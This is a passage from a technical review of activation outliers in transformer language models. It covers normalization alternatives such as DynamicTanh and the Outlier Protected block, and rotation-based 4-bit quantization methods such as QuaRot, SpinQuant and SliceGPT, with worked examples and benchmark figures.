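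The training setup is the most likely explanation. RMSNorm divides each vector by its current size, while α changes only gradually during training. If a typical value of α · x is 0.5, the slope of tanh there is 0.79. If the stream then suddenly grows tenfold, the output of RMSNorm stays the same, but α · x becomes 5, where the slope is 0.0002. Almost no gradient gets through, so the layer has trouble recovering. Higher learning rates change the weights faster, which makes such jumps more likely. Sun and colleagues used a base learning rate of 0.0003 for both versions, about a fourteenth of the Qwen team's baseline rate.

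The successful LLaMA runs also needed special preparation. The 2025 paper added a learned scale after the embeddings and used trial runs of 30 billion tokens to choose the starting value of α for each model size. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* used the embedding scale to make a 1-billion-parameter model converge, and found that other starting values gave drastically worse results. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over only the learning rate, and the best value was at the edge of the range.

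But a low learning rate isn't enough. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested DynamicTanh at rates down to 0.0001, with starting values of α based on the original recommendations. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training loss was still 3.877 with DynamicTanh, compared with 3.203 with RMSNorm.

Whether a model trains successfully with DynamicTanh also depends on chance and architecture. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained six small Llama-style models with DynamicTanh, and two stayed near their starting loss. In follow-up runs, Verma replaced SwiGLU with a GELU-gated block, and all three models converged. When Verma instead replaced either of two other Llama components, two of three models still failed. The products that SwiGLU computes may be large enough to push tanh into its flat range.

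Verma also found that DynamicTanh lowered validation loss by 27 percent when a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 1 million tokens, but raised it by 19 percent with 118 million tokens. With little data, the limit on activations kept the model from memorizing the text. But the amount of data cannot explain the disagreement between the larger studies. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA run used about 29 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 in Verma's experiments, and its loss was only 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm.

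DynamicTanh is a poor test of whether models need outlier-driven rescaling, partly because it preserves some information about a vector's length. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so a longer vector still gives the next block a stronger input. The gates lowered the loss from 2.216 to 1.969, but they might have helped by making training more stable in general.

### Training without normalization layers

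He et al. removed the normalization layers more successfully. They first showed that simplifying these layers isn't enough to prevent outliers. A model whose RMSNorm had no learned gains still developed them, and its kurtosis was the highest of the versions they compared. Outliers therefore don't require small gains. Without gains, the next weight matrix could suppress an outlier by having small weights on that coordinate.

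They then designed the Outlier Protected block, which replaces the benefits of normalization with separate mechanisms:

1. It multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward block by a factor below 1, roughly proportional to 1/√depth, which limits how quickly the stream changes from layer to layer.
2. It keeps attention scores from growing so large that each token attends to a single position, usually by normalizing the queries and keys. Without such a control, training became unstable.
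3. In some versions, it also rescales the inputs to the feed-forward nonlinearity.

These models reached perplexities of 18.9, 16.2 and 13.9 at 100 million, 320 million and 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 19.1, 16.2 and 13.9 for standard models. The losses also matched closely when He and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter models on 90 billion tokens, and kurtosis remained at least ten times lower than in the standard model. The 7-billion-parameter model described earlier also used this block. Its loss matched the standard model's and its kurtosis stayed low, but it trained on only 6 billion tokens, so a difference could still emerge with longer training.

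The smaller outliers made quantization easier. With default training settings, 8-bit quantization raised the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model with the new block from 15.64 to 16.01, while the standard model's perplexity roughly quadrupled.

These results show that a transformer can train well without large outliers, but they don't refute the rescaling hypothesis. Without normalization layers, a longer vector gives the next block a stronger input, so an outlier is less useful for controlling the input's strength. The block still normalizes queries and keys, so a large value in the stream could rescale those, but not the values or the feed-forward inputs.

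### Outliers and the similarity between inputs

He and colleagues explain why normalization encourages outliers by relating kurtosis to signal propagation, the study of how similarities between inputs change from layer to layer. Deep transformers tend to make the vectors of different tokens more alike. As before, X has one row for each of n tokens, and C = XᵀX/n. We scale X so that the average square of its entries is 1. The derivation has four steps.

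1. For any symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix times itself.
2. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change the trace, so XᵀX · XᵀX and XXᵀ · XXᵀ have the same trace. The squared entries of XᵀX therefore have the same sum as those of XXᵀ.
3. The entries of XᵀX are n times those of C. Its squared diagonal entries add up to n²d · Kurt, where Kurt is the kurtosis of coordinate sizes.
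4. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between tokens. If every token's vector has length √d, as it does after RMSNorm without gains, each dot product is d times a cosine similarity.

Dividing both sums by n²d gives

Kurt + (1/d) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² = d · mean(cos²)

where the mean covers all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. He and colleagues state the identity in terms of dot products, which does not require vectors of equal length.

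If tokens become more similar, the right-hand side grows, so the left-hand side must grow too. This puts pressure on kurtosis to rise, He and colleagues argue. They acknowledge that this step isn't rigorous, because the off-diagonal entries of C can grow instead. For example, suppose d = 1,000 and all tokens have the same vector, so the right-hand side is 1,000. If that vector is (1, 1, …, 1), kurtosis is 1 and the off-diagonal term is 999. If it has a single nonzero coordinate, kurtosis is 1,000 and the off-diagonal term is 0.

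The off-diagonal term can't be negative, so kurtosis can't exceed d · mean(cos²). High kurtosis therefore requires strong similarity between tokens (or opposite directions, since the cosines are squared), and we should expect kurtosis and similarity to rise together even if similarity does not cause outliers. In a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme kurtosis, above 1,000, also had the highest average similarity, above 0.8, and the two peaked at about the same time during training.

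Multiplying each block's output by a factor below 1 reduced both similarity and kurtosis. This intervention gives somewhat better evidence, but it doesn't show whether similarity drives kurtosis or the reverse, and similarity alone cannot explain why outliers align with the coordinate axes. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization before each block and optimizers that use a separate step size for each weight.

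### A protected stream for the answer

A June 2026 experiment kept normalization and changed the residual stream instead. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests the idea that outliers arise because one stream has to hold both temporary results and the final answer. Its design, Ledger Residuals, has a scratch stream s, which blocks can write to and erase from, and a protected stream p:

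pₗ = pₗ₋₁ + cₗ · M(sₗ)

At each step l, a learned map M transforms the scratch stream, and a gate cₗ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the result to add. Blocks cannot overwrite p, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from p alone.

The table describes the largest coordinate in models with 290 million parameters. The comparison model normalizes queries and keys, which is a known way to reduce outliers. The sparsity penalty discourages additions to the protected stream.

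| Stream | Average size relative to the median coordinate | Size on the first token relative to all tokens | Layers where it is the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard, normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| Protected | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected, six times the sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

An outlier appeared in the protected stream, and the stronger penalty concentrated it further on the first token. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations in whichever stream it uses to compute its output, which suggests that these activations have a function.

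Simple copying could also explain the result. The map M starts as the identity, so at first the protected stream receives scaled copies of the scratch stream. The outlier lies on coordinate 22 in both streams, as we would expect if the protected stream inherited it. Fixing M to a random rotation would help separate the explanations. An inherited outlier would then appear along the direction to which M maps coordinate 22, while a rebuilt one could appear on any axis.

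The standard model is also an awkward baseline for a claim about massive activations, because its largest coordinate was no larger on the first token than on average. That coordinate looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. The model with normalized queries and keys had a weaker outlier, which nearly vanished on the first token. All the 290-million-parameter models had similar perplexities, from 55.4 to 57.7. These results, from one training run per design, show that a second stream does not prevent outliers while the blocks still read a normalized scratch stream. They do not show that the model needs outliers to hold its answer.

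### Large values as a way to reduce gradients

Massive activations may have a function that matters only during training. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) proposed that these values grow because they weaken the gradients reaching a sink token. If token t gives the sink an attention weight aₜ, and the gradient at that head's output for token t is gₜ, the gradient at the sink's value vector is Σₜ aₜgₜ. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average token receives a total weight of 1. A first token that receives 0.4 from each of 2,000 tokens has a total of 800, so any component that the gradients share becomes large when they are summed.

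In the models tested, the first token's gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 positions. Massive activations like those in LLaMA2-7B raise the root mean square to about 46. If no RMSNorm gain exceeded 1, they would shrink the gradient at least 46-fold as it passed back through the normalization.

Chen and colleagues tested the proposal with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by |v|²/(|v|² + K), where K is a constant learned for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so this factor weakens their gradients the most. In a 300-million-parameter model, it reduced the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the other tokens' gradients from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, but attention sinks remained.

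V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, so Chen and colleagues trained another version that changed only the gradients. Massive activations shrank in that version too. This is strong evidence that the forward computation does not require such large values, because the model could still have used them in the usual way. A 1-billion-parameter model with full V-scale performed about as well as the baseline on standard benchmarks. The experiments covered only Llama-style models without mixture-of-experts layers. They also concern massive activations, and outlier dimensions may have a different cause.

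### Artifact or function

The dispute over whether models need outliers combines three separate claims: that models need some way to rescale, that they need large values, and that those values must lie on coordinate axes.

There is moderately strong evidence that models with standard normalization use outliers for rescaling. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate to models, outliers shrank and predictions improved slightly, as we would expect if the outliers had been substituting for the gate. But they did not investigate why rescaling helps, and the small effects on loss don't show that rescaling is essential.

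The evidence suggests that transformers don't generally need large values. GatedNorm, V-scale and the Outlier Protected block all reduced them with little or no loss in performance. Sun and colleagues had similar success with other forms of normalization and concluded that massive activations are an artifact of the standard design. Outliers may still have a function in the models that form them. Removing them from a trained model can make it collapse because training adjusted the other weights to work with them, even though a different design would have worked without them.

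Rescaling is not a strong reason for outliers to lie on coordinate axes. If we spread the outlier of 100 evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each receives about 3.2. If the rest of the vector is perpendicular to this direction, the root mean square is still 3.32, and normalization shrinks the rest by the same factor as before. The next block then has to suppress that direction instead of one coordinate. Separate gains for each coordinate could favor the axes, because one small gain is enough to suppress a single coordinate. But outliers also form on the axes in models without separate gains.

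The most direct evidence that large activations don't need to align with individual coordinates comes from a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Its activations were still large, but no coordinate stood out, and it predicted text about as well as the ordinary model.

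## Rotating a trained model before quantization

A better optimizer or architecture helps only if we train the model ourselves. Most people who quantize a language model start from one that already has outliers, and rotation invariance lets them deal with these without retraining. They rotate the residual stream so that no coordinate stands out, adjust the weights so that the model still computes the same function, and then round to 4 bits.

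### Why one outlier ruins 4-bit rounding

With 4 bits, absmax quantization rounds each value in a vector to a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, and the largest magnitude sets the step:

step = maxⱼ |xⱼ| / 7

Quantizing x = (11.9, 0.8, −0.8, −0.5) with a step of 1.7 rounds every entry with magnitude below half a step, 0.85, to zero. The result is (11.9, 0, 0, 0), which preserves the outlier exactly but loses the other three entries. The squared errors add up to 1.53.

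Now we rotate the vector before quantizing it, using a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value. Its rows are ½ · (1, 1, 1, 1), ½ · (1, −1, 1, −1), ½ · (1, 1, −1, −1) and ½ · (1, −1, −1, 1).

1. Rotate. Hx = (5.7, 5.4, 7.0, 5.7).
2. Quantize. The largest value is 7.0, so the step is 1, and the result is (6, 5, 7, 6).
3. Rotate back. This matrix is its own inverse, so multiplying by H again gives (12, 1, −1, 0).

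The squared errors now add up to 0.34, less than a quarter of the original error. The smallest value is still lost, but the other two are roughly right. In a real model the next weight matrix can absorb step 3, so rotating back takes no extra work.

The crest factor of a vector, its largest magnitude divided by its root mean square, predicts the relative error from rounding. If rounding errors spread evenly over a step, their mean square is step²/12. The 4-bit step here is the largest magnitude divided by 7, so the mean squared error is the squared crest factor divided by 588 (12 · 7²), as a fraction of the vector's mean square. In the example, rotation lowered the crest factor from 1.99 to 1.17.

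The gain is larger in wide vectors. In the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, Jokar (2026) explains that a random rotation reduces the crest factor from as much as √d to the order of √(log d). With d = 4,096, the crest factor can be as high as 64. A Gaussian vector of that width has a crest factor of about 3.8, which gives an error of 2.5 percent.

Rotation also reduces outliers in current models. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) studied five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The inputs to their weight matrices had average crest factors of 7.5 to 47.2. The inputs to the feed-forward output matrix were the most extreme, and 4-bit rounding turned 93 to 98 percent of their values into zeros, which removed 19 to 31 percent of the vectors' squared length. After a full Hadamard rotation, the crest factors were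 between 3.5 and 3.9 and the rounding error was 2.1 to 2.6 percent. About a fifth of the values at the feed-forward output matrix still became zero, but they held only 0.5 percent of the squared length.

### Rescaling coordinates without mixing them

An earlier remedy rescales the axes without rotating them. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit weights and activations. Outliers were about 100 times larger than most values, which left ordinary coordinates with two or three of the 256 available levels. In a simulation with the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, using a separate scale for each coordinate kept average accuracy at 69.4 percent, compared with 69.5 percent at full precision and 32.9 percent with one scale per token. But a model cannot undo such scales after the matrix multiplication, which was also a problem for LLM.int8().

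SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by dividing each input coordinate j by a factor sⱼ and multiplying the weights that read it by the same factor:

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

Here Xⱼ holds the values of coordinate j on sample texts, Wⱼ holds the weights that multiply it, and α is usually 0.5. The product stays the same, and the division usually adds no computation because it can be folded into the preceding normalization layer.

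Suppose an outlier coordinate peaks at 100, and the ordinary coordinates and the weights peak at 1. Then s is 10 for the outlier and 1 for the rest, so the outlier shrinks to 10 and the weights that multiply it grow to 10. With 8 bits, the activation step is 10/127, or about 0.08, which is fine enough for the ordinary coordinates. With 4 bits, the step is about 1.4, so every ordinary value below 0.7 in magnitude rounds to zero. *DFRot* (2024), a paper on rotation methods, objects more generally that rescaling only transfers outliers from the activations to the weights. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so it can spread an outlier over all of them.

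### Making an ordinary model rotatable

Before rotating the stream, we have to move the gain for each dimension and, in older models, LayerNorm's mean subtraction out of the normalization layers. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) moves both into the neighboring matrices, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

1. Fold the gains. Let n be the normalized vector, g the gains, and A a matrix that reads the result. Multiplying n by the gains and then by A is the same as multiplying it by A · diag(g). We therefore multiply column j of A by gⱼ and set all the gains to 1. Every matrix that reads from the same normalization layer needs this change, including the unembedding matrix after the last one.
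2. Fold the biases. If LayerNorm also adds a learned vector b, the block receives the constant Ab, which we add to the block's own input bias.
3. Move the mean subtraction. Subtracting the mean from x is multiplication by M = I − (1/d) · 11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. The stream is a sum of the embedding and the blocks' outputs, so we can subtract the mean from each part before adding it. We replace every embedding vector e by Me and every writing matrix B by MB, and treat output biases the same way. A block that used to write (5, 1, 3, 3) now writes (2, −2, 0, 0). The stream always has mean zero, and RMSNorm gives the result that LayerNorm gave before.
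4. Merge the rotation into the embeddings, the reading and writing matrices and the unembedding matrix, as in the derivation of rotation invariance.

Models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding need two separate copies after this procedure, because only the unembedding matrix absorbs the final gains.

Folding the gains into the weights without rotating can make activations harder to quantize. Small gains often shrink outlier dimensions before the next block. After folding, the weights include these small factors, and we have to quantize the outliers at full size. A rotation applied after folding has to handle these larger outliers.

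### Hadamard matrices, random signs and the fast transform

A Hadamard matrix, scaled to preserve length, has entries of 1/√d and −1/√d and perpendicular rows. We can build one for any power of two by starting from the single number 1 and doubling:

H₂ₙ = (1/√2) · [ Hₙ, Hₙ ; Hₙ, −Hₙ ]

The semicolon separates the top half of the matrix from the bottom half. Because all the matrix entries have the same absolute value, a lone outlier of size a becomes a/√d or −a/√d in every coordinate.

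The same property can also create an outlier. The vector (3, 3, 3, 3) has none, but it lies along the first row of the 4-by-4 matrix, so multiplying by H turns it into (6, 0, 0, 0). The usual protection is to flip the sign of each coordinate at random before applying H. If we flip only the third sign, multiplying by H gives (3, −3, 3, 3). With four coordinates, half of all sign choices would still produce an outlier for this vector, but with thousands of coordinates this is extremely unlikely.

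Because of the doubling pattern, the multiplication also takes little compute. For the vector in the first example, we replace each neighboring pair by its sum and difference, which turns (11.9, 0.8, −0.8, −0.5) into (12.7, 11.1, −1.3, −0.3). Doing the same for the first and third values, and for the second and fourth, gives (11.4, 10.8, 14.0, 11.4). Halving these gives (5.7, 5.4, 7.0, 5.7), the same result as before.

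Each round takes d additions or subtractions, and there are log₂ d rounds, so the total is d log₂ d operations. For d = 4,096, this is about 49,000 operations, whereas an ordinary matrix multiplication would need 16.8 million multiplications. The speed matters only for rotations that the model computes while it runs, because a rotation merged into the weights adds no computation at run time, whatever its form.

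Many models have widths that are not powers of two. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) handles most of these by combining a Hadamard matrix whose size is a power of two with a small known Hadamard matrix. The feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 70B, for example, have 28,672 neurons, which is 1,024 × 28.

### From QuIP to QuaRot

Random rotations entered language-model quantization through work on weights. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, call a weight matrix with m rows and n columns μ-incoherent if

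max |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ · ‖W‖ / √(mn)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The right-hand side is μ times the root-mean-square entry, so the smallest possible μ is the crest factor of the matrix.

QuIP is also meant to turn the directions in which rounding errors do the most harm away from the axes. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of H = E[xxᵀ], an average over sample inputs x (H here is not a Hadamard matrix). If Ŵ is the rounded version of the weight matrix W, the mean squared change in the layer's output is tr((Ŵ − W)H(Ŵ − W)ᵀ). QuIP replaces W by UWVᵀ and H by VHVᵀ, where U and V are random orthogonal matrices. This leaves the error measure unchanged and, with high probability, makes both matrices incoherent. QuIP then rounds the columns one at a time and adjusts each column for the errors made so far.

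With 2-bit weights, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 6.3 under QuIP and 123.9 under OPTQ, which uses an equivalent rounding procedure without rotations. The full-precision model scored 3.3. With 4-bit weights the two methods were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.6, so rotation made little difference for this model at that precision. QuIP also has to multiply by V and Uᵀ around every weight matrix while the model runs. Chee and colleagues built U and V from smaller blocks to reduce the number of operations from n² to about n√n, but generating a token with a 66-billion-parameter model still took 81 milliseconds, compared with 53 for OPTQ.

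QuIP# replaced these rotations with Hadamard matrices and random signs, which are faster and give a tighter bound on μ. It also rounds eight weights at a time to points of the E₈ lattice, the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, and fine-tunes the model during quantization. Tseng and colleagues measured the effect of each change on Llama 2 70B with 2-bit weights and longer test texts. Perplexity fell from 5.90 with QuIP to 4.58 with Hadamard rotations, 4.16 after adding the lattice and 3.91 after adding fine-tuning, compared with 3.12 at full precision. *SQUAT* (Loeschcke, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of the lattice to train models whose weights take about two bits each.

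QuIP and QuIP# leave activations at 16 bits, so the hardware still does its arithmetic at high precision. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the activations as well. It quantizes the weights, activations and key-value cache to 4 bits, and merges as many of the rotations as possible into the weights.

### Where QuaRot applies its rotations

QuaRot rotates five kinds of vectors in a Llama-style model.

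| Vector | Merged into the weights | Computed live |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The whole rotation | Nothing |
| Values, within each head | The whole rotation | Nothing |
| Attention output, across heads | The inverse, into the output matrix | The rotation |
| Queries and keys, within each head | Nothing | The rotation of both |
| Feed-forward neurons | The inverse, into the output matrix | The rotation |

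Rotating the stream adds no computation at inference because every read and write has a linear operation on both sides, whose weights can absorb the rotation. The same is true of the values. An attention head only takes weighted sums of value vectors from different positions, which does not mix their coordinates, so we can merge a rotation into the value matrix and cancel it by merging its inverse into the output matrix.

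Merging the rotation into each head's value matrix does not mix the heads, so an outlier in one head would still dominate the input to the output matrix. QuaRot therefore mixes the heads with a second, smaller Hadamard transform. The model must compute this transform during inference because each head uses its own attention weights.

The Hadamard rotation of queries and keys has to be computed at inference time because Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through angles that depend on position. A Hadamard matrix does not commute with these rotations, so it has to be applied after them. Only the keys go into the 4-bit cache, but the queries need the same Hadamard rotation so that the two Hadamard rotations cancel in the dot product.

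In the feed-forward block, a rotation cannot pass through the nonlinearity, so QuaRot applies the Hadamard transform after the nonlinearity and merges its inverse into the output matrix.

Ashkboos and colleagues count one and a half live transforms per layer, a full one for the neurons and half of one for the attention output. The count appears to omit the small transforms of queries and keys. They report that a live transform adds at most 7 percent to the time of a 4-bit matrix multiplication, a figure that applies to the feed-forward output matrix. In their timings on single texts, the transform added 9 to 19 percent for matrices the size of the attention output matrix, but the 4-bit version was still more than twice as fast as the 16-bit one. A complete 4-bit layer of Llama 2 processed a prompt 2 to 3.3 times as fast as a 16-bit layer, depending on model size, and used less than a third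 of the memory during generation.

### What QuaRot achieved in 2024

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama 2 with 4-bit weights and activations. QUIK keeps 256 outlier coordinates at higher precision, much as LLM.int8() does.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
| QUIK | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
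| QuaRot, a separate scale for every 128 values | 5.93 | 5.26 | 3.61 |

The comparison with SmoothQuant is not entirely fair, because SmoothQuant was designed for 8 bits and its weights were quantized by simple rounding, while QuaRot's were quantized with GPTQ (also called OPTQ). With simple rounding, QuaRot's perplexity on the 7B model rises to 8.37, still about a tenth of SmoothQuant's. At 8 bits, QuaRot with simple rounding raised the model's perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.50.

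Llama 3 was harder to quantize than Llama 2. QuaRot raised Llama 3's perplexity from 6.14 to 8.16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.86 to 6.66 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 10.7 points for Llama 3 70B, compared with 1.1 points for Llama 2 70B.

When Ashkboos and colleagues merged a random orthogonal matrix into the stream instead of a Hadamard matrix, perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.45 for Llama 2 7B and from 3.79 to 4.07 for the 70B model. The reason may be that a Hadamard matrix spreads outliers more evenly, as it does for the toy vector with one outlier of 100 among 1,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding wipes out the noise completely. After a random rotation, the coordinates have a standard deviation of 3.3 and the largest is about 11, and the rounding error is about 22 percent of the noise's variance.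 With a Hadamard matrix, the outlier adds exactly 3.16 or −3.16 to every coordinate, so the largest value is only about 6.4 and the error falls to about 7 percent.

### Results from 2026

According to Jokar, most research on 4-bit quantization now starts with rotation or a similar transformation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu recently tested models with QuaRot's rotations. They also tuned the clipping, which sets the quantization step from a fraction of the largest value (usually 70 percent) and cuts off values beyond the resulting range. The next table gives perplexity and percent accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions that models answer from memory.

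| Model | Perplexity, full precision | 4-bit activations | 4-bit weights too | TriviaQA, full precision | 4-bit activations | 4-bit weights too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 | 8.74 | 56.2 | 50.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 | 11.25 | 35.5 | 29.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 | 8.90 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 | 9.53 | 53.4 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

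Without rotation, 4-bit activations made these models unusable. On a smaller sample of text, perplexity was 142 for Llama-3.2-3B and 35,162 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Rotation prevents this collapse, but perplexity understates the damage that remains. With 4-bit activations, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell by 10 to 23 percent. The models lost rare facts most often. After quantization, each of the four models failed 43 to 51 percent of the questions that only it had answered correctly before. Three of the models failed only 6 to 9 percent of the questions that all four had answered correctly. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of facts, so the pattern is not specific to rotation or rounding.

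QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix for at least one layer width in 10 of 42 popular open models. Such a layer can be rotated in smaller blocks of coordinates, but an outlier then spreads only within its own block. In Qwen3-4B, the input to the feed-forward output matrix has 9,728 coordinates, and its crest factor was still 7.0 after rotation in 19 blocks of 512. Sathyanarayanan and Xu built a full-width matrix from known Hadamard matrices of sizes 76 and 128, which lowered the crest factor to 3.85. This reduced the drop in TriviaQA score from 11.2 to 6.0 points, averaged over three random choices of signs, with about the same amount of computation.

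Rotation is less useful when small groups of values have their own scales. Suppose every 16 coordinates of the toy vector with the outlier of 100 share a scale. Without rotation, the outlier ruins only the other 15 values in its group, and the total error is about 2 percent of the noise's variance. A Hadamard rotation spreads the outlier into every group and raises the error to about 4 percent. In *GyRot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Llama 3 8B and found that rotation clearly helped with large groups but worsened perplexity with small groups and simple rounding. They propose rotating blocks of 1,024 coordinates, which limits how far each outlier spreads, and giving each group of 32 values its own scale.

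Companies often release models quantized in small groups. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 with 4-bit weights use no rotation or rescaling. They rely on group scales, higher precision for sensitive parts and, in some cases, training with quantization. Some other official 4-bit releases do rotate or rescale their weights. Releases in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, which gives each group of 16 values its own scale, also quantize activations to 4 bits, and their documentation doesn't mention rotation.

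## Choosing the rotation, deleting directions, and where rotation falls short

QuaRot draws its Hadamard rotations at random. Every draw gives the same model at full precision, but not after rounding. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama 2 7B in 100 random trials, rounded its weights and activations to 4 bits, and measured average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests. Accuracy was 13 points higher with the best random orthogonal matrix than with the worst. Random Hadamard matrices mostly did better, but their results still differed by up to 6 points.

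The spread comes from rounding each coordinate separately, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes even though the unrounded model's output does not. The same matrix rotates the stream at every layer, so an unlucky choice can increase rounding error throughout the network.

### Learning a rotation

SpinQuant trains the rotation instead of drawing it at random. It learns one matrix for the residual stream and a smaller one in each layer for the values inside attention heads. Both merge into the weights. The rotations computed at inference time remain fixed Hadamard matrices, because only Hadamard matrices have the fast transform. Training adjusts the learned rotations, with the weights frozen, to lower the quantized model's prediction loss on 800 text samples.

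An ordinary gradient step would change R into a matrix that is no longer orthogonal, and the model would then compute a different function. SpinQuant avoids this with the Cayley transform:

1. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to R.
2. Form Y = ½(GRᵀ − RGᵀ). Transposing Y gives −Y.
3. Replace R by (I + A)⁻¹(I − A)R, where A = (α/2)Y and α is the step size.

(The paper prints the two signs in step 3 the other way round, which would raise the loss for a positive α.)

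To see that the new matrix is orthogonal, let C = (I + A)⁻¹(I − A). Since Aᵀ = −A, CᵀC is (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹(I + A)⁻¹(I − A). The four factors commute, so they cancel to I. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then C has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. The corresponding ordinary gradient step would multiply R by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which stretches every vector by 41 percent.

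One hundred such steps take about 30 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. With 4-bit weights, activations and key-value cache, Llama 2 7B scored 64.0 percent, compared with 66.9 percent at full precision. The next table compares learned rotations with random Hadamard matrices in the same positions.

| Model | Full precision | Random Hadamard | Learned |
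|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 52.4 | 68.6 |

The 16-point gain on Mistral is probably a misprint. In both settings the paper reports, Mistral's scores with random Hadamard matrices are identical to its scores for a different method, learned rotations without live transforms. Adding the live transforms to random rotations raised accuracy by about 9 and 14 points in the two Llama models, but the reported gain in Mistral is only 1 point. The Llama results suggest that learning the rotation usually adds about 2 points.

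Learning the rotation helps much more when a random rotation fails. With simple rounding of the weights, Llama 3 70B scored 41.3 percent under QuaRot and 70.1 percent under SpinQuant. With GPTQ, the scores were 65.1 and 69.3 percent.

The choice of starting rotation hardly matters once the rotation is trained. Before training, Llama 2 7B with simple rounding averaged 49.4 percent with random orthogonal matrices and 59.0 percent with Hadamard matrices. After training, the averages were 61.6 and 61.8 percent. Many different rotations therefore seem to work about equally well, and training seems mainly to avoid the bad ones.

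### Deleting the weakest directions

A rotation can also make a model smaller. Suppose a two-coordinate stream takes the values (5, 4) and (−3, −4) on two tokens. Deleting the second coordinate would lose a value of magnitude 4 on each token. If we first rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the vectors become (0.71, 6.36) and (0.71, −4.95), and deleting the first coordinate loses only 0.71 on each token.

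SliceGPT, which supplied the proof of rotation invariance, does this with thousands of coordinates.

1. Fold the gains and any mean subtraction into the weights, run the model on sample texts, and collect the normalized vectors that enter each block.
2. Compute XᵀX, where X has one row per token, and use its eigenvectors as the new axes, ordered from the strongest direction to the weakest.
3. Rotate the weights to match.
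4. Delete the last coordinates, along with the columns of the reading matrices and the rows of the writing matrices that belong to them.

Step 2 does not subtract the mean, so a direction with a large constant value counts as strong, and SliceGPT keeps it. Normalization also gives every token's vector the same length, so one token with a massive activation cannot outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

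Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use a single rotation for the whole model but found that the strong directions differ from block to block. Each block therefore has its own rotation, and changing the stream's axes between blocks takes an extra matrix multiplication that the neighboring weights cannot absorb. The extra matrices also offset some of the savings, so deleting 30 percent of the directions removed only about a quarter of Llama 2 70B's parameters, leaving 51.6 billion.

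The table shows the effect of deleting 25 percent of the directions. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, in percent. The sample texts were Wikipedia articles for the perplexity columns and instructions with answers from the Alpaca dataset for the accuracy columns. The last column shows the results after a short fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, sliced | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, sliced | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
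|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 66.2 | 65.3 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 6.30 | 71.8 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | – | – | 72.2 | 62.5 | 65.2 |

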